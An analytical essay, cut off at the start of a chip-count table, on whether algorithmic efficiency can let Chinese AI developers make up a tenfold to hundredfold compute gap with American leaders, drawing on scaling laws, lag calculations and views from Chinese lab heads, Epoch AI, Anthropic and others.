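# Can algorithmic efficiency make up for a tenfold to hundredfold compute gap in AI?

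## Compute gaps, scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

On 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude", or a factor of ten to a hundred. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu. The translation is from ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

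Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This work is called compute, and researchers measure it for a single training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more compute have generally turned out better. The compute needed for a given result falls over time as researchers find better network designs, training methods and data. *AI software progress*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI that tracks these gains, describes them as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. A developer with little compute can therefore hope to compensate with greater efficiency. This applies most obviously to Chinese laboratories, but also to anyone else with much less compute than the leader, including many makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run.

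### What the compute goes to

The compute gap is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and its size depends a lot on which kind of compute the ratio includes. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, experiment compute goes into the trial runs that help researchers design that final run, and inference compute runs the finished model for users. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, also put much more into experiments than into final training runs. By contrast, Lin said that deliveries to customers take up the vast majority of his team's compute at Alibaba, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research.

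The gap in total compute can differ widely from the gap in compute for research or for a single training run. Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of compute and a follower has 100. If the leader uses 30 percent to serve customers and the follower uses 80 percent, they have 700 and 20 units left for research and training, a 35-fold gap. If the follower then puts half of its 20 units into one large training run, while the leader divides its compute among many projects and gives its flagship run 100 units, the gap between those two runs is tenfold.

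Lin's figure is imprecise. He spoke of compute "overall", without separating training from experiments, and "ours" could mean Alibaba's or China's. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, describes him as comparing American laboratories with Chinese ones. Only training compute enters the formulas that predict how good a model will be. Experiment compute matters indirectly, because it affects how fast a developer finds better methods.

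### What a tenfold gap costs in the Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The standard one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest with over 16 billion, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). To the results they fitted this formula, which people call the Chinchilla law after the model that the team built to test its findings:

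L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable, and no amount of compute removes it. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens, D. The sum of these last two terms is the reducible error.

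In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula again and got different constants from those in the 2022 paper. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early because the code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the paper had also rounded its exponents. The 2022 constants imply that the best use of compute is about 70 tokens per parameter, but two other methods in the same paper gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train the Chinchilla model. The new constants are more credible because they also give about 20, though they are still somewhat uncertain, with a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent.

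| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| a (exponent on model size) | 0.34 (unrounded 0.3392) | 0.3478 |
| b (exponent on data) | 0.28 (unrounded 0.2849) | 0.3658 |
| Compute exponent ab/(a+b) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible error with a tenth of the compute | 1.43 times | 1.51 times |
| Reducible error with a hundredth of the compute | 2.04 times | 2.27 times |

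The last three rows follow from the rest. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, where C is the training compute. With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The best split is the point at which a model one percent larger would gain exactly as much as one percent more tokens, and that happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The two penalties therefore keep the same proportion to each other at every budget. It follows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting each back into its own term gives the same power of C both times:

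L − E = constant × C^(−ab/(a+b))

A developer that uses the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute has 43 to 51 percent more reducible error. With a hundredth of the compute, its reducible error is roughly double the leader's.

The differences in predicted loss are small in absolute terms. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Under the re-fit, the best use of that budget is a model with about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. The predicted loss is 1.97 with the full budget, 2.05 with a tenth of it and 2.17 with a hundredth. At these losses, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of 13.9, 12.8 and 11.4 percent, respectively. However, halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute under the re-fit, and nearly 90 times under the 2022 constants.

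All of this is extrapolation for the developers of 2026, whose models are far larger than those used for the fit. *Skaling*, a paper from August 2026, gives some idea of the risk by comparing its own modified formula with the Chinchilla form. It reports that on one set of training runs the new formula explains 99.8 percent of the variation in loss and the Chinchilla form 99.5 percent, so the choice hardly matters within the measured range. Outside that range, the new formula's errors are mostly smaller than the Chinchilla form's, and in one test they are about a sixth as large.

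Developers also deliberately depart from the best split between parameters and data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers train small models on far more data because small models take less compute to run. A follower that has to serve many users with few chips has good reason to do the same, and its training loss will then be somewhat higher than the calculation above assumes.

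### From error on text to capability

A given reduction in loss does not produce a fixed gain in what a model can do. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with about the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both on 19 kinds of text, from legal opinions to film subtitles, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on every one. It also scored more than seven percentage points higher on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Yet Gopher did better in four subjects, including college mathematics (37 percent against 32) and econometrics (43 against 38.6). Some of that is probably noise, since each subject has few questions, but the gains from lower loss still varied across subjects.

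Exams and benchmarks add another distortion, because the same gain in capability can raise a score by different amounts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope of the curve is one, a better training run that adds one unit of capability raises the score of a model that started three units below the benchmark's difficulty from 5 to 12 percent, and that of a model that started level with it from 50 to 73 percent. When a benchmark is far too hard for both models, the score doesn't show the gain at all. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model. To address this, Ho and colleagues fit a single capability number for each model across many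 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The Chinchilla law also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training on problems with checkable answers can raise capability considerably, as can distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but L does not capture these gains. "Fifty percent more reducible error" therefore does not mean that a model is half as good or that it scores any particular number of points lower on an exam. It is usually safer to compare methods by how much compute each would need to reach the same capability.

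### Effective compute, catch-up and frontier progress

A training method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given capability. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. For example, if new methods need a tenth of the compute that methods needed two years earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with the new methods counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute relative to the earlier year.

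Chinchilla is a modest example of an efficiency gain. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, a poor split of compute between model size and data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a better split would have matched Gopher's loss with a third to a half of the compute, depending on which constants one uses, so the discovery was equivalent to a twofold to threefold increase in compute. Once DeepMind published it, any developer who read the paper could get the same gain, regardless of how many chips they had.

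The term "algorithmic progress" is used for two different rates, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about catching up. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. It is fairly easy to measure from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the yearly gain, due to better algorithms, in what the most capable model can do at a given compute budget. Measuring it requires estimating what today's largest budget would have produced with last year's methods, and usually nobody has run that experiment.

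The two rates can differ in either direction. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs, neither of which helps the leader go further. But some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, as an example. Such innovations can advance the frontier while doing little for a developer with a small budget.

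### How long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level

Take a leader that has just reached some capability, and a follower whose training compute is smaller by a factor that stays fixed. Call that factor the gap. Each year, catch-up progress divides the compute needed for that capability by some number, the yearly efficiency gain. The follower gets there when these divisions have added up to the gap:

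months needed = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 times to about 60 times, depending on the method and on what counts as progress.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Months, gap of 10 | Months, gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 50 |
| 6 times | 15 | 31 |
| 16 times | 10 | 20 |
| 60 times | 7 | 13 |

A hundredfold gap takes exactly twice as long to close as a tenfold one, because the time is proportional to the logarithm of the gap (rounding obscures this in the last row). In the middle rows, a tenfold gap takes ten to fifteen months to close. This is the relevant calculation for estimating when developers with modest means will be able to reach a particular capability.

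The formula assumes that efficiency keeps improving at a steady pace at the capability level in question, and that the follower gets new methods as soon as they exist. The follower then still needs time for the training run, which Epoch AI puts at about three months even for a developer who instantly knows how to copy an innovation. The formula also assumes that the leader used its compute well. If the leader wasted some, the gap is smaller than it looks. The table holds the follower's compute fixed, which makes it too pessimistic for a growing company. If the company's training compute doubles every year, a threefold yearly efficiency gain has the effect of a sixfold one, and the wait to close a tenfold gap drops from 25 months to 15.

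### How far a follower stays behind a moving leader

By the time the follower arrives, the leader has moved on. Suppose that both sides improve alike: their physical training compute grows at the same rate, and both benefit equally from better algorithms. Effective compute then grows by the same factor for both each year, and the follower always has the effective compute that the leader had some months before. That number of months is the lag:

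lag in months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

The lag stays constant over time. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A tenfold gap then means a lag of about 10 months, and a hundredfold gap about 20 months. The next table keeps the fivefold growth in physical compute and varies the efficiency gain.

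| Yearly efficiency gain, both sides | Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag, gap of 10 | Lag, gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 times | 30 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 16 times | 80 times | 6 months | 13 months |

The lag gets shorter down the table only because more progress is made each month. In every row, the follower still has a tenth or a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. Under the Chinchilla law, a follower with a tenfold gap has 43 to 51 percent more reducible error than the leader at every date, although the absolute difference shrinks as the error falls. Efficiency gains available to both sides therefore shorten the lag but don't close the compute gap, so reports of rapid algorithmic progress, even if accurate, are not by themselves evidence that a follower is about to catch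 up.

To close the gap, the follower needs an advantage that the leader does not share. If the follower's efficiency improved 4 times a year and the leader's 3 times, with physical compute growing equally, the follower would need eight years to make up a tenfold gap and sixteen to make up a hundredfold one. If the rates were 6 and 3 times, it would need a little over three years for the tenfold gap and a little under seven for the hundredfold one. A one-off threefold saving that only the follower has, from distillation for instance, would cut a tenfold gap to about 3.3. With effective compute growing 15 times a year, the lag would fall from 10 months to 5 and then stay there.

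The same formula can convert an observed lag into a gap in effective compute. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about fivefold, half the low end of Lin's range. The two figures could differ because the gap in training compute is smaller than the overall gap, because the followers get something from the leaders that the leaders cannot get from them, or because the assumed growth rate is wrong.

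That growth rate is the weakest assumption here. The formula requires it to be steady and equal on both sides. If it slowed to threefold a year, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 25 months, even though the gap itself had not changed. The formula also requires a constant compute gap, but export controls or a burst of data-centre building can change the gap within a year or two. Finally, the formula treats capability as a function of effective compute alone, so it cannot account for differences in the observed lag that arise when a developer uses its compute on the wrong things or a leader keeps its best model private.

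## Three views of whether efficiency can make up for compute

People who have worked on this question mostly hold one of three views. Some expect the compute gap to keep followers behind however much they improve their algorithms. Others expect efficiency to shrink the leader's advantage until it hardly matters. A third group thinks followers will stay close, because copying takes few resources, but won't overtake the leader. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification, and a few of the people discussed below give good arguments for two of them.

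### The gap is structural

The case for a lasting gap goes like this:

1. With the same methods, more training compute gives a better model, and the American leaders have far more compute than their Chinese rivals.
2. An efficiency gain multiplies whatever compute a developer already has. If both sides use it, the ratio between them stays the same.
3. A follower can't keep its own discoveries for long, because the leader can read its papers, study its models and hire its researchers.
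4. Finding new gains takes experiments, and experiments take compute, so the leader should find more of them.
5. The follower therefore stays behind for as long as the compute gap lasts.

At the January summit in Beijing, the moderator asked Lin Junyang how likely it was that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20 percent and called even that "very optimistic". eWeek attributes an estimate of less than 20 percent to researchers from several companies, but in ChinaTalk's abridged transcript only Lin gives a number. He also said that one of Qwen's small models, with 1.8 billion parameters, began as an internal test model because the team lacked the compute to run every experiment on its 7-billion-parameter model. Small experiments save compute, but a team that relies on them can miss a method that helps only at larger scale.

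Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the same audience that the gap "might still be widening". His reason was that American companies keep most of their models closed, so comparing published models can make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the most explicit version of the argument about experiments. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that better algorithms are "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and that finding them takes a lot of compute. A laboratory with more compute can test more ideas and apply each one that works to more chips. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as companies use their models for more of the research behind the next ones. It credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers, but thinks they have stayed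 close largely through smuggled or rented American chips and mass distillation of American models. Anthropic thinks the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off both.

Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with the Chinese developers. It also asks the US government for tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and support for exports of American AI, all of which would help its business. The argument is also hard to test in this form, because if a follower stays close, that counts as evidence of loopholes, and if it falls behind, that counts as evidence that compute is decisive.

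In *Why America Wins*, a defense of its scenario of AI development up to 2028, the forecasting group AI Futures Project puts more weight on leaks. Companies learn a lot about a rival's model by using it and reading the documents that come with it, and they hire one another's researchers. The group thinks this is why no big company in either country trails the others by much more than a year. Leaks make it hard for a follower to be much more efficient than the leader for long. But they also count against Anthropic's idea that a compute advantage compounds into an algorithmic one, which only works if the leader can keep its discoveries private.

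The AI Futures Project also asks whether China could make up the difference with more researchers. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that China has two to four times as much talent. In the group's model of automated research, a workforce a thousand times larger, all as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster because there isn't enough compute to test everyone's ideas. The group says China's advantage "barely even registers" on that scale.

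This argument seems to underrate talent. If research speed rises as a fixed power of the workforce, and a thousandfold increase in researchers makes research 25 times faster, the exponent is about 0.47. Four times the talent would then make research 1.9 times faster. If doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed, the exponent for compute is 0.53, and the fivefold American chip advantage that the group assumes would make research about 2.4 times faster. A fourfold talent advantage would therefore offset most of the chip advantage in research, though not in the final training run. The group's stronger reply is that this talent advantage may not exist, since the US recruits from the whole world.

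The group's conclusion also depends on timing. The group expects the decisive period to come in 2027 and 2028, before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI holds a more cautious version of the structural view. He considers whether a developer with little compute could find better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. He argues that each must help the follower much more than the leader, because otherwise "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". He doubts that a developer that runs fewer experiments and pays lower salaries will make more discoveries. Copying helps both sides, since leaders also follow the academic literature and hire from smaller laboratories. Training on the leader's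 outputs favours the follower, and Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He calls his evidence limited and doesn't rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the answer.

### Efficiency closes the gap

The opposing case accepts that the leader has more compute and denies that this will continue to matter much:

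1. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let a fixed budget buy several times more effective compute each year.
2. Followers get these gains too, even if some arrive late.
3. A model's error falls as a small power of effective compute, so each further multiplication of compute removes less error than the one before.
4. In many uses a model only has to be good enough, and at best it can be right every time.
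5. The leader's practical advantage therefore shrinks towards nothing, even if its spending grows faster.

The mathematical version comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A "meek" model is one that a developer builds or runs on a limited budget. The three MIT researchers compare two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The meek developer spends the same amount every year, while the leader raises its spending 3.57 times a year. Both get 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year from better hardware and a further factor of 2.8 from better algorithms. Effective compute then grows 3.9 times a year for the meek developer and 14 times for the leader. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, the difference in loss after t years is

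difference = A × C0^(−0.155) × [3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

where C0 is the starting compute and A is about 1,070. Both terms in the square brackets start at one and fall towards zero, the leader's faster. So the difference first opens up, as the leader pulls ahead, and then closes, because the leader has little error left to remove while the meek developer is still removing it. It peaks after 3.3 years. With the older scaling exponent of 0.057, from before Chinchilla, the peak comes after about ten years.

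The next table applies their formula at several dates and adds two other measures of the same gap.

| Years from start | Leader's compute relative to follower's | Difference in loss | Follower's reducible error relative to leader's | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 1.8 times | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 2.7 times | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7 times | 4.8 years |
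| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 52 times | 9.6 years |

The leader's and follower's loss figures converge, as Gundlach and colleagues claim. But after ten years the follower makes seven times as much avoidable error as the leader, and its lag grows every year. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these measures matters.

Chinese laboratories are better placed than the $1,000 developer because their budgets also grow. If the compute gap stays steady, as in the previous section, only the difference in loss shrinks.

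Gundlach and colleagues argue that small differences in loss are also small in practice. They calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. With the numbers above, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after twenty years. The models become harder to tell apart, but an ideal judge would still need only a long paragraph, while a human judge would need more.

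They also translate loss into scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and again find a gap that opens and then closes. The leader keeps its advantage for longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent. The first would complete a 50-step task 61 percent of the time, and the second 8 percent.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include all three authors of the earlier paper, work out when the argument holds. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the difference between two developers goes to zero even though one's compute keeps growing faster, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up close to the ceiling. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), given some conditions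 on its shape. To see why, suppose the leader's compute grows as b^t and the follower's as a^t. The logarithms are t × log b and t × log a, and the difference between them keeps growing. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference, log(log b / log a). Since log(log C) rises only about 7 percent between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, almost any unbounded measure that improves noticeably with compute will be mighty.

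The same skill often has both a meek measure and a mighty one. The share of correct answers on an exam is meek because it can't exceed 100 percent. The number of nines in a model's reliability (99 percent, then 99.9, then 99.99) has no ceiling and grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so it is mighty. The length of task that a model can complete is also mighty. If each step fails independently with probability e, the longest task the model can complete at least half the time has about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and 690 at 0.1 percent. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a tenfold compute gap gives the follower about 1.4 times the leader's reducible error. If errors per step follow the same ratio, the follower can complete tasks about 70 percent as long as the leader's at any given time, and the difference in steps keeps growing.

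The case for convergence is therefore much narrower than the 2025 title suggests. It is strong for capabilities where a model only has to be good enough. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer no longer helps against humans. For such capabilities, they expect limits on compute to delay a rival but not to hold it back permanently. For unbounded capabilities, they think compute controls can sustain a gap.

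Both papers also assume that followers keep receiving algorithmic gains. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders may hide some of their gains, which would slow convergence, but the result still holds as long as some progress is shared. Gundlach and colleagues are least confident in their assumption that models will keep learning to predict a fixed body of human text. They don't know whether their result holds when models learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate, or when two models compete directly and a small edge can decide who wins.

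Unlike the points above, the argument from scarcity requires the follower to be cleverer than the leader. On this view, developers with few chips have to find savings that richer ones never look for, so their efficiency improves faster. Lin made this argument at the summit, despite his 20 percent estimate. He said that the rich sometimes waste chips on models that turn out to be useless and have little incentive to design algorithms and computing systems together, whereas "perhaps poverty forces change". He hoped that model and chip teams might eventually design their products jointly. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team had asked him whether models would still be Transformers three years later, since a new chip would take that long. He couldn't say, and he now regrets not pushing for joint design. He thought the chance of such innovation was small but real.

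Ho gives another reason why a shortage of compute might lead to more efficient methods. A failed experiment wastes more compute when the training run is larger, so leaders may stick to proven methods while laboratories with less compute try risky ones that could save a lot of it. But a leader could also test risky methods in small side projects, and it could run more of them.

Other speakers at the summit described efficiency as a research programme. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reported that his team had doubled what it got out of each training token by using Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). That halves the compute needed to train a model of the same size. It would shrink a tenfold compute gap to fivefold if Moonshot alone could use Muon, but Yang described it in public, so rivals could use it too. Tang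 wanted to measure how much intelligence a developer gains per unit of investment. He was sure that 2026 would bring a new paradigm that did better on this measure, but he was not sure that Zhipu would find it.

Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent who previously worked at OpenAI, disagreed most clearly with Lin. He thought the probability that the most advanced AI company would be Chinese was "actually quite high". In his experience, Chinese teams replicate a discovery very quickly and often improve on it, as Chinese manufacturers did with electric cars. Once a new approach has appeared, he said, "we can use very few GPUs and very high efficiency to do better locally" (GPUs are the chips used for AI).

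Yao was optimistic about China, but with conditions, and he did not claim that efficiency can replace chips. He said that if compute becomes the bottleneck, China needs to make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. It also needs business customers who will pay for AI and more researchers willing to try unproven ideas. He was confident that Chinese teams could work out a proven method like pretraining within months, but much less confident about problems like long-term memory, where nobody knows what will work.

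### A follower can stay close but not pass

The third view takes the falling cost of capabilities from the optimists and the leader's continuing advantage from the pessimists:

1. Efficiency gains let followers reach capabilities that only the leader had before.
2. The same gains let the leader reach new ones.
3. Trailing the leader brings extra savings, because the follower can see what works and learn from the leader's models.
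4. These savings apply only to what the leader has already done, so they shrink as the follower gets closer.
5. The follower therefore settles at some distance behind, and it needs more compute or original work to get past.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how access can widen while leaders stay ahead. They plot model performance against money spent on training compute. Better hardware provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation, so both shift the curve. The shift lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and raises the performance achievable on a given budget, which they call the performance effect. Because both effects come from the same shift, whatever lowers the cost for followers also raises the performance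 leaders can get from their budgets.

They imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual whose budgets stay constant while efficiency improves. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability X. As efficiency improves further, the mid-sized company can train one too, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large investor has moved well beyond X. The access effect can be large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell by more than 99 percent, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This doesn't show that anyone caught up with the leader of 2021.

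The model assumes constant budgets, equal access to efficiency gains and no use of other people's models. When Pilz and colleagues relax the first two assumptions, the leader does better, because its spending has grown faster and it keeps some discoveries private. When they relax the third, followers do better, especially if the leader publishes its model's parameters. The lead can also fade when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits in the early 2000s, when accuracy passed 99 percent. But a tiny lead can be worth a lot in direct competition, such as automated trading, where a slightly faster system takes the profit.

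A later ChinaTalk essay on what would happen if the US slowed its AI development focuses on the savings from being second. It calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Distillation is one form. A follower also learns which methods are worth trying from blog posts, gossip and sometimes spies. It can buy training data, or the simulated tasks in which models practise, months after the leader did and for perhaps a tenth of the price. Of two otherwise identical laboratories, the one that waited would therefore spend much less to get the same result.

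The essay builds on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this alone would put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks that distillation cuts that lead by about half, which roughly fits the observed lag. By the lag formula in the previous section, a 13-month lag from a 16-fold gap implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, and halving the lag is equivalent to giving the follower four times as much compute. This is close to Ho's guess that learning from the leader's models narrows the gap severalfold.

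Drafting alone doesn't lead to overtaking, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the months a follower saves are proportional to the months it trails, since a longer lag means more finished work to learn from. If compute alone would put it 13 months behind and drafting saves one month for every month it actually trails, it ends up 6.5 months behind. If drafting became twice as effective, the lag would fall to 4.3 months. However effective drafting gets, the lag never reaches zero, because at zero there would be nothing left to copy.

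Drafting also makes followers depend on the leader's release schedule. The ChinaTalk essay argues that if American laboratories held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change. If the gap comes from compute, as the structural view holds, a delay in release should matter less.

At least one Chinese company, ByteDance, seems to have taken the limits of copying seriously. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told its AI research team, Seed, in July 2026 that it would not rely on distillation, even if this meant falling behind rivals for a while. TechNode (2026) notes that the report did not describe a companywide ban on all distillation. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as translated by the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Zhang's reason was that distillation would at best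 keep closing the gap, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass".

This is a journalist's paraphrase of a private meeting. The Information, an American technology publication, reported instead that ByteDance banned distillation to avoid trouble with the White House. LatePost, as summarised in Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, denies this and dates the policy to 2023. It also describes a dispute inside Seed, where more of the researchers came to see distillation as a way to compensate for having less compute as American laboratories moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Their view is compatible with Zhang's, since distillation could well be the best way to keep up without being a way to win.

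AI Under Heaven adds that companies have an incentive to imitate. A company with few chips and many domestic rivals does best to let someone else test a risky idea and then copy it if it works, but if every company does this, the industry will produce few ideas of its own. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, similarly warned in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't move from imitation to originality.

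In cycling, though, riders who sit behind others often win the final sprint because they have saved their strength. Ho argues that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so a follower that copies cheaply can put the savings into chips or its own ideas, and that it is easier to overtake the leader from close behind. Yao says Chinese carmakers went from copying to leading. The third view is right that copying by itself doesn't take a developer past the frontier, but it may well be a sensible first stage for one that intends to do something else later.

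### Three different targets

People disagree partly because they mix up three targets: reaching a fixed capability level, matching the leader at the same date, and overtaking the leader.

All three views allow that a follower can reach a fixed level of capability, such as what the leader can do today, but they differ on how long it takes. Fixed levels matter most for dangerous capabilities, because the harm may depend on whether a model can do a certain thing at all, and much less on whether another model can do more. Falling training costs are good evidence that followers will reach fixed levels, but not that they are catching up with the leader.

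A follower can match the leader only if it has an advantage the leader doesn't share, or if the task has a ceiling beyond which a better model makes no difference. Gundlach and colleagues show only that the second is possible. In 2030, a bank that uses AI to sort invoices might see no difference between the leader's model and the follower's, while a laboratory that wants its AI to do months of unsupervised research sees a large one.

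Efficiency gains that both sides share can't help the follower overtake the leader, even in the most optimistic model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the follower's error approaches the leader's but never falls below it. Narrowing the gap is therefore worth little when only the best model is rewarded, as when a contract goes to the top scorer.

Lin's 20 percent and Yao's "quite high" are estimates of the chance of overtaking. Both men considered factors other than algorithms, including better Chinese chips and a greater appetite for risk, so neither estimate shows what efficiency could do by itself. Lin's low odds are also consistent with Chinese models staying a few months behind for years.

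### Where the views part

The size of the gap depends on what one compares. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, a fivefold gap. But in its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its share into one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world total, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The gap between the two largest projects is then at most twofold. Efficiency would have to make up for much less in that scenario than under Lin's figure of one to two orders of magnitude.

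Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, but this lag alone can't settle which view is right. Each view can explain it, whether by a compute gap that hasn't changed much, a larger gap that drafting partly offsets, or public benchmarks that make models look more alike than they are. Changes in the lag would be better evidence. Growth in the lag when American companies restrict access to their models, with compute unchanged, would favour the drafting view, while growth when the compute gap widens, with access unchanged, would favour the structural view.

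A fast rate of catch-up would shorten the wait for any fixed capability, but even a very high rate is compatible with the structural view if the leader benefits equally. The dispute is about who benefits. Anthropic and Ho expect most discoveries to come from those who can run the most experiments, while the scarcity argument is that those with little compute will find savings that those with more overlook. If some of the most important gains also work better at large scale, the leader would benefit more even if everyone shared them equally.

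According to both Ho and the ChinaTalk essay, borrowing from the leaders is worth a several-fold difference in compute to a follower, but American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Followers can still see the code a model writes and test whether it works.

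The convergence argument would be weakened most by a change in the returns to compute. It assumes that models learn from a fixed supply of human text, so they gain less from each further multiplication of compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and developers reward what works, may not reach such a limit for a long time, and large-scale trial and error takes compute that distillation can't fully replace. But it also produces skills that a follower can copy once the leader sells access to the model. Whether reinforcement learning widens the gap therefore depends partly on whether copying those skills takes less compute than learning them from scratch.

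## How large the compute gap is and where it is heading

The United States has roughly five to seven times as much AI compute as China, which is less than Lin's figure of ten to a hundred times. The ratio between leading companies is more often ten to sixteen. In 2026, the American chip designer Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, its main Chinese rival. A ratio of a hundred or more appears only in estimates of what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone.

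### Chips by country

No government or company publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count the chips they get through every route. It counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022.

| How Chinese developers get the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
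|---|---|---|
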